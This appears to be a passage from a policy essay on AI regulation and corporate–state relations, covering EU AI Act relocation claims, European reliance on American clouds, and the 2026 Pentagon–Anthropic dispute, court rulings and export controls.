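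More than 150 executives told the European Parliament in 2023 that the proposed Act could lead to "highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad" and investors withdrawing their capital. They included Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of Renault and Siemens (Fortune, 2023). A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply. OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025 and still sells in the EU.

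The Act applies according to where a company sells AI, but the executives' warning assumes that it depends on where the company develops it. A developer that moves from Paris to San Francisco still has to obey the Act when it sells to Parisians. Europe was also short of compute before the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Long waits for grid connections in Germany and the Netherlands better explain why a data centre wasn't built there than the Act does, because the Act applies equally to data centres in Ohio. In the Carnegie model, a data centre in Finland, an EU country, was also worth almost as much as an American one.

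Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He also cites a review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The review is useful evidence against exaggerated warnings about regulation, although pollution limits on factories differ from rules on AI. The claim about investment is weaker, since rich countries tend to have both more regulation and more to invest in.

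The AI Act might still lead founders to start companies in America, even though it treats American and European companies alike once they sell in Europe. An American start-up can grow at home and deal with the Act when it is large enough to hire lawyers, while a European one usually has to comply from its first customers. The Act's lighter rules for small companies reduce this disadvantage but do not remove it.

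Rules that apply to all AI sold in a market could also slow AI development without moving it elsewhere. If the Act made every developer release models later, a comparison of developers in Paris and San Francisco would show no difference. Counting the companies that move can therefore test the warning that they would leave, but it can't settle whether the Act is too burdensome.

### American clouds on European soil

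Europeans can regulate AI sold in Europe, but they mostly run it on American companies' computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure services, according to Duffy in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*. A customer that has built its software and trained its staff around one provider may find it expensive to leave. Switching to another AI model may not help, because competing models can depend on the same cloud provider, according to Marciniak (2026) in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

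The treatment of Russia frightened European governments. American providers stopped taking new Russian customers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in June 2024 the US Treasury made them cut off the existing ones. Most Europeans didn't object at the time, but under Trump they began to wonder whether the US government could do the same to them. One European minister told Duffy, "We never thought the United States would be a threat." In March 2025 the Dutch parliament passed eight motions to reduce reliance on American technology companies, including one calling for a Dutch sovereign cloud.

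This divides cloud owners by nationality. The American providers want to keep their European customers, so they offer local control. Amazon has set up a separate "European Sovereign Cloud" in Brandenburg, Germany, with staff who live in the EU. Microsoft offers European customers their own encryption keys and European oversight of its engineers' access. Hirschman expected such concessions from owners who have no better place to take their business. A provider that has put billions into European data centres needs European customers to use them.

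European providers want governments to favour them instead. In March 2025 nearly a hundred European companies and groups, including Airbus and the French cloud provider OVHcloud, asked the Commission to require public bodies to "buy European". OVHcloud's data centres are as hard to move as Amazon's, and both companies must obey European law, so mobility predicts the same position for both. Rivalry explains the difference much better, because a rule that disqualified American owners would give European providers a market they have struggled to win on price and quality.

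The European providers' argument is more than self-interest, though, because American owners remain subject to the Cloud Act even when they use local buildings and staff and hold the data in Europe. Microsoft France's head of legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without French consent. Encryption protects the data if only the customer has the keys, but running an AI model usually means decrypting the data on the provider's machines. Encryption also does not protect customers against an order to stop the service.

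In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, a cloud company that runs Microsoft's software. Bleu has no American owner for the US government to give orders to, but the government could order Microsoft to stop supplying updates. The service would probably keep working for a while and then become unsafe, as Russian systems did. Even a provider with European owners and software needs Nvidia's chips, which are subject to American export rules.

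## The US government's disputes with Anthropic

The US government also relies on American AI companies, and in 2026 it clashed with Anthropic over whether a supplier may limit how the government uses its models. Mobility gives no clear prediction about disputes like this, but this one shows which companies were willing to support a limit on the government they depend on.

### Two forbidden uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see nor stop the military's use of Claude. While these limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a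 top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had written existing surveillance law without AI in mind.

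On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government needed it.

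At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

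Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement.

In the exit and voice game, a firm has leverage only if it can leave and the government wants to keep it. The Pentagon had good reason to keep Anthropic. In February Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that a senior official admitted replacing it would be massively disruptive. But in the game, a firm can leave without being punished. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic threatened the sales the company would have relied on after leaving.

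### Split rulings

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal district court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Request for emergency relief | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
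| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers.

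The Washington court interpreted a broader statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company "manipulates" a product when it trains a model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

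Katsas's reasoning could apply to other companies, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. But the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so a developer on good terms with the Pentagon faces less risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

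For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but Lin's ruling stops it from banning all their dealings with Anthropic. The government only had to win once to create risks for everyone involved, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also kept replacing Claude while the judges deliberated. Michael said in June that the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through, MeriTalk reports.

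### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems by February. As the government cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. Sam Altman later acknowledged that the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance*.

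OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the contract allows "all lawful purposes", but that OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and can verify that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, but it may have kept more practical control, because Anthropic had no way to monitor Claude once the military had it. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. OpenAI's control would be tested if its systems blocked something that the Pentagon considered lawful.

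On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a smaller developer. Oracle joined the list a few hours after the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Google agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. Two months before the announcement, the Pentagon had depended on Claude alone for classified work, so the new agreements left Anthropic with much less bargaining power.

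### Why Microsoft went to court

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all said they would keep selling Claude through their cloud services for non-defence work, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). They had money at stake, including Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic and a $3 billion stake held by Google's parent company, according to Benzinga's *Amazon, Google And Microsoft Keep Anthropic AI For Clients*.

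Only Microsoft is known to have backed Anthropic in court under its own name. In a brief filed on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) asked the California judge to pause the designation. It agreed that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance, but on weapons it objected only to machines that "could independently start a war", a narrower limit than Anthropic's. Most of the brief was about costs. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the military, and it complained that the Pentagon had given contractors no time to switch, though it had allowed itself six months.

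The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no brief from a cloud provider, chip designer or rival developer in the Washington case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, did file one supporting Anthropic. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a similar brief in California.

Every company in the table needed something from the government.

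| Company | Interest in Anthropic | What it needed from Washington | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Sells Claude and builds it into its own products | Defence contracts and chip licences for the Emirates | Filed a brief for Anthropic, then joined the May agreements |
| Amazon | Investor, and sells Claude | Defence contracts and licences for chips abroad | Kept selling Claude and joined the agreements |
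| Google | Investor, sells Claude and supplies chips, but has a competing model | Defence contracts and licences for some foreign data centres | Kept selling Claude and joined the agreements |
| OpenAI | Competitor | Support for Stargate and permission for chips in Abu Dhabi | Accepted "all lawful purposes" |
| SpaceX | Competitor, through xAI | Launch and radio licences | Joined the agreements |
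| Nvidia | Sells chips across the industry | Export licences | Joined the agreements |

Five of these companies may have stayed silent because they depend on the government. OpenAI and SpaceX may also have done so because they are Anthropic's rivals and could win the work it lost. Microsoft is harder to explain, because it is a major defence contractor and had as much reason as any company to stay silent. But its defence contracts also gave it a reason to object, since it would have had to rebuild the products that contained Claude.

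Amazon has a stake in Anthropic but did not file a brief, so a stake was not enough to make a company speak out. Mobility doesn't explain the difference either, because all three cloud providers have data centres they can't move. Microsoft's brief was polite. It asked for a pause and a negotiated settlement, and seven weeks later Microsoft was among the companies the Pentagon approved for classified work. A company can apparently disagree with the government in court and keep its contracts, at least if it does so carefully.

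TechNet, the CCIA and two other trade associations went further, arguing in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon had probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech. They also warned that if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a supply-chain ban, companies would reconsider selling to the government. An association can make this argument without exposing any one member to reprisal. TechNet and the CCIA had both opposed the limits a legislature placed on developers in SB 53, but they wanted a court to limit the executive. This is much what Ansell and Samuels would expect from owners who fear the state more than the voters.

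### The order of 12 June

The second dispute began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share their most advanced models with the government for review. Just Security notes that it explicitly created no mandatory licensing.

Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models or to let any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to technology can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. To ensure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, according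 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Lutnick justified the controls by saying that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the models became available again the next day.

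The letter forbade sending model weights abroad, even though they seem to be a developer's most mobile asset, and Anthropic's staff and offices were under the government's jurisdiction. It stopped worldwide sales of both models within about a day, whereas Texas's pauses in 2026 did not affect data centres that were already running.

Some critics saw the order as another punishment for Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the administration was using regulation to hurt a company it disliked. The order named only Anthropic, and the company and the administration were still fighting in court. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

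But the government soon put pressure on OpenAI too. On 26 June OpenAI said it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. It complied but objected to making such a process "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic's attitude was not officials' only concern. However, OpenAI got a gradual release, while Anthropic had to take down models that people were already using.

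### How voluntary testing becomes licensing

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

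A developer might treat a government request as an order because it fears a shutdown. Suppose it believes that refusing a review carries a 50 percent chance (an invented figure) of an 18-day shutdown, about as long as the June controls lasted. It would then lose nine days of sales on average by refusing. If it cared only about sales, it would accept any review that delayed its release by less than nine days, even though no law requires one. It would accept a longer delay if it expected a longer shutdown.

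A proper licensing law would at least specify what companies had to prove, how long officials could take and where to appeal. Just Security argues that the president could not have created a mandatory system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped one. An informal system can be harder to challenge, because a company that holds back a model voluntarily may have no formal decision to contest. Officials can also apply an informal system to one company and not another.

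The June letter was based on export law, which Congress wrote. But under the Commerce Department's earlier advice, export controls did not cover even renting out chips, and Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend them to AI models and access to those models.

### Who speaks for the voters?

Hegseth defended his position in democratic terms, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier the military relies on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product.

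Voters cannot remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as they can a president. If the few companies able to build the best models all refused the same military use, they would be making defence policy without having been elected. Anthropic's limits are also only contract terms, so, like a company's safety policy, they are not a democratic check.

But refusing to sell something is different from governing. Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. The Pentagon could have kept full control of its operations by ending the contract. Forbidding contractors to use Claude in business unrelated to the Pentagon did not add to that control. The argument against Anthropic would have been stronger if Claude had been irreplaceable, but Hegseth could then have turned to the Defense Production Act, a law passed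 by Congress.

The phrase "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as far as the law does, even though it appears to leave the decision to legislators. Amodei's point was that surveillance law had fallen behind. Congress could update the law, but it would need to know what the Pentagon is doing with AI. Senator Warren's office (2026) complains that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about limits in its AI contracts and has not told Congress or the public how it uses these tools.

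Secrecy is also the main objection to the June order and the framework. Voters cannot read the rules, so they cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. Congress had also not voted on the question. One could still defend both measures as democratic, because the officials acted under an elected president's direction and can lose their jobs at the next election, but that defence would be stronger if the rules were public.

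Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A company on bad terms with the president has an interest in such a process, so the statement doesn't prove that Anthropic supports it on principle. But the power to block releases would also bind Anthropic under friendlier governments.

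### Can a company afford to oppose its own government?

Tan and Thelen expect companies with fixed assets to ally with the state. Anthropic owned few data centres, but it could not easily leave the United States, and after the June letter it could not have taken its newest models abroad. It nevertheless opposed the government and stayed in business.

Anthropic could withstand the government's pressure for several reasons. It had plenty of customers outside the government, and the California judge suspended the ban within four weeks. The cloud providers had their own reasons to keep selling Claude. Much as Lindblom would have expected, the government also still wanted Anthropic's help, even while calling the company a threat to national security. In April, while the lawsuits continued, senior White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security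 Agency had begun using it. The government's interest may not protect Anthropic for long, because a developer whose models fall behind has much less to offer.

Opposing the government still hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic has also lost its Pentagon business, and that loss will stand unless the company wins on appeal.

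A company that depends on defence contracts could hardly have taken the same risk. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers of language models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The share of a company's revenue that comes from the government seems to matter more here than how easily it could move its assets.

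In February, when the Pentagon was still negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI over classified work, Axios reported an admission that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. Any of the three companies may have decided against asking for firmer limits because of the fight, but that decision would not have produced a lawsuit.
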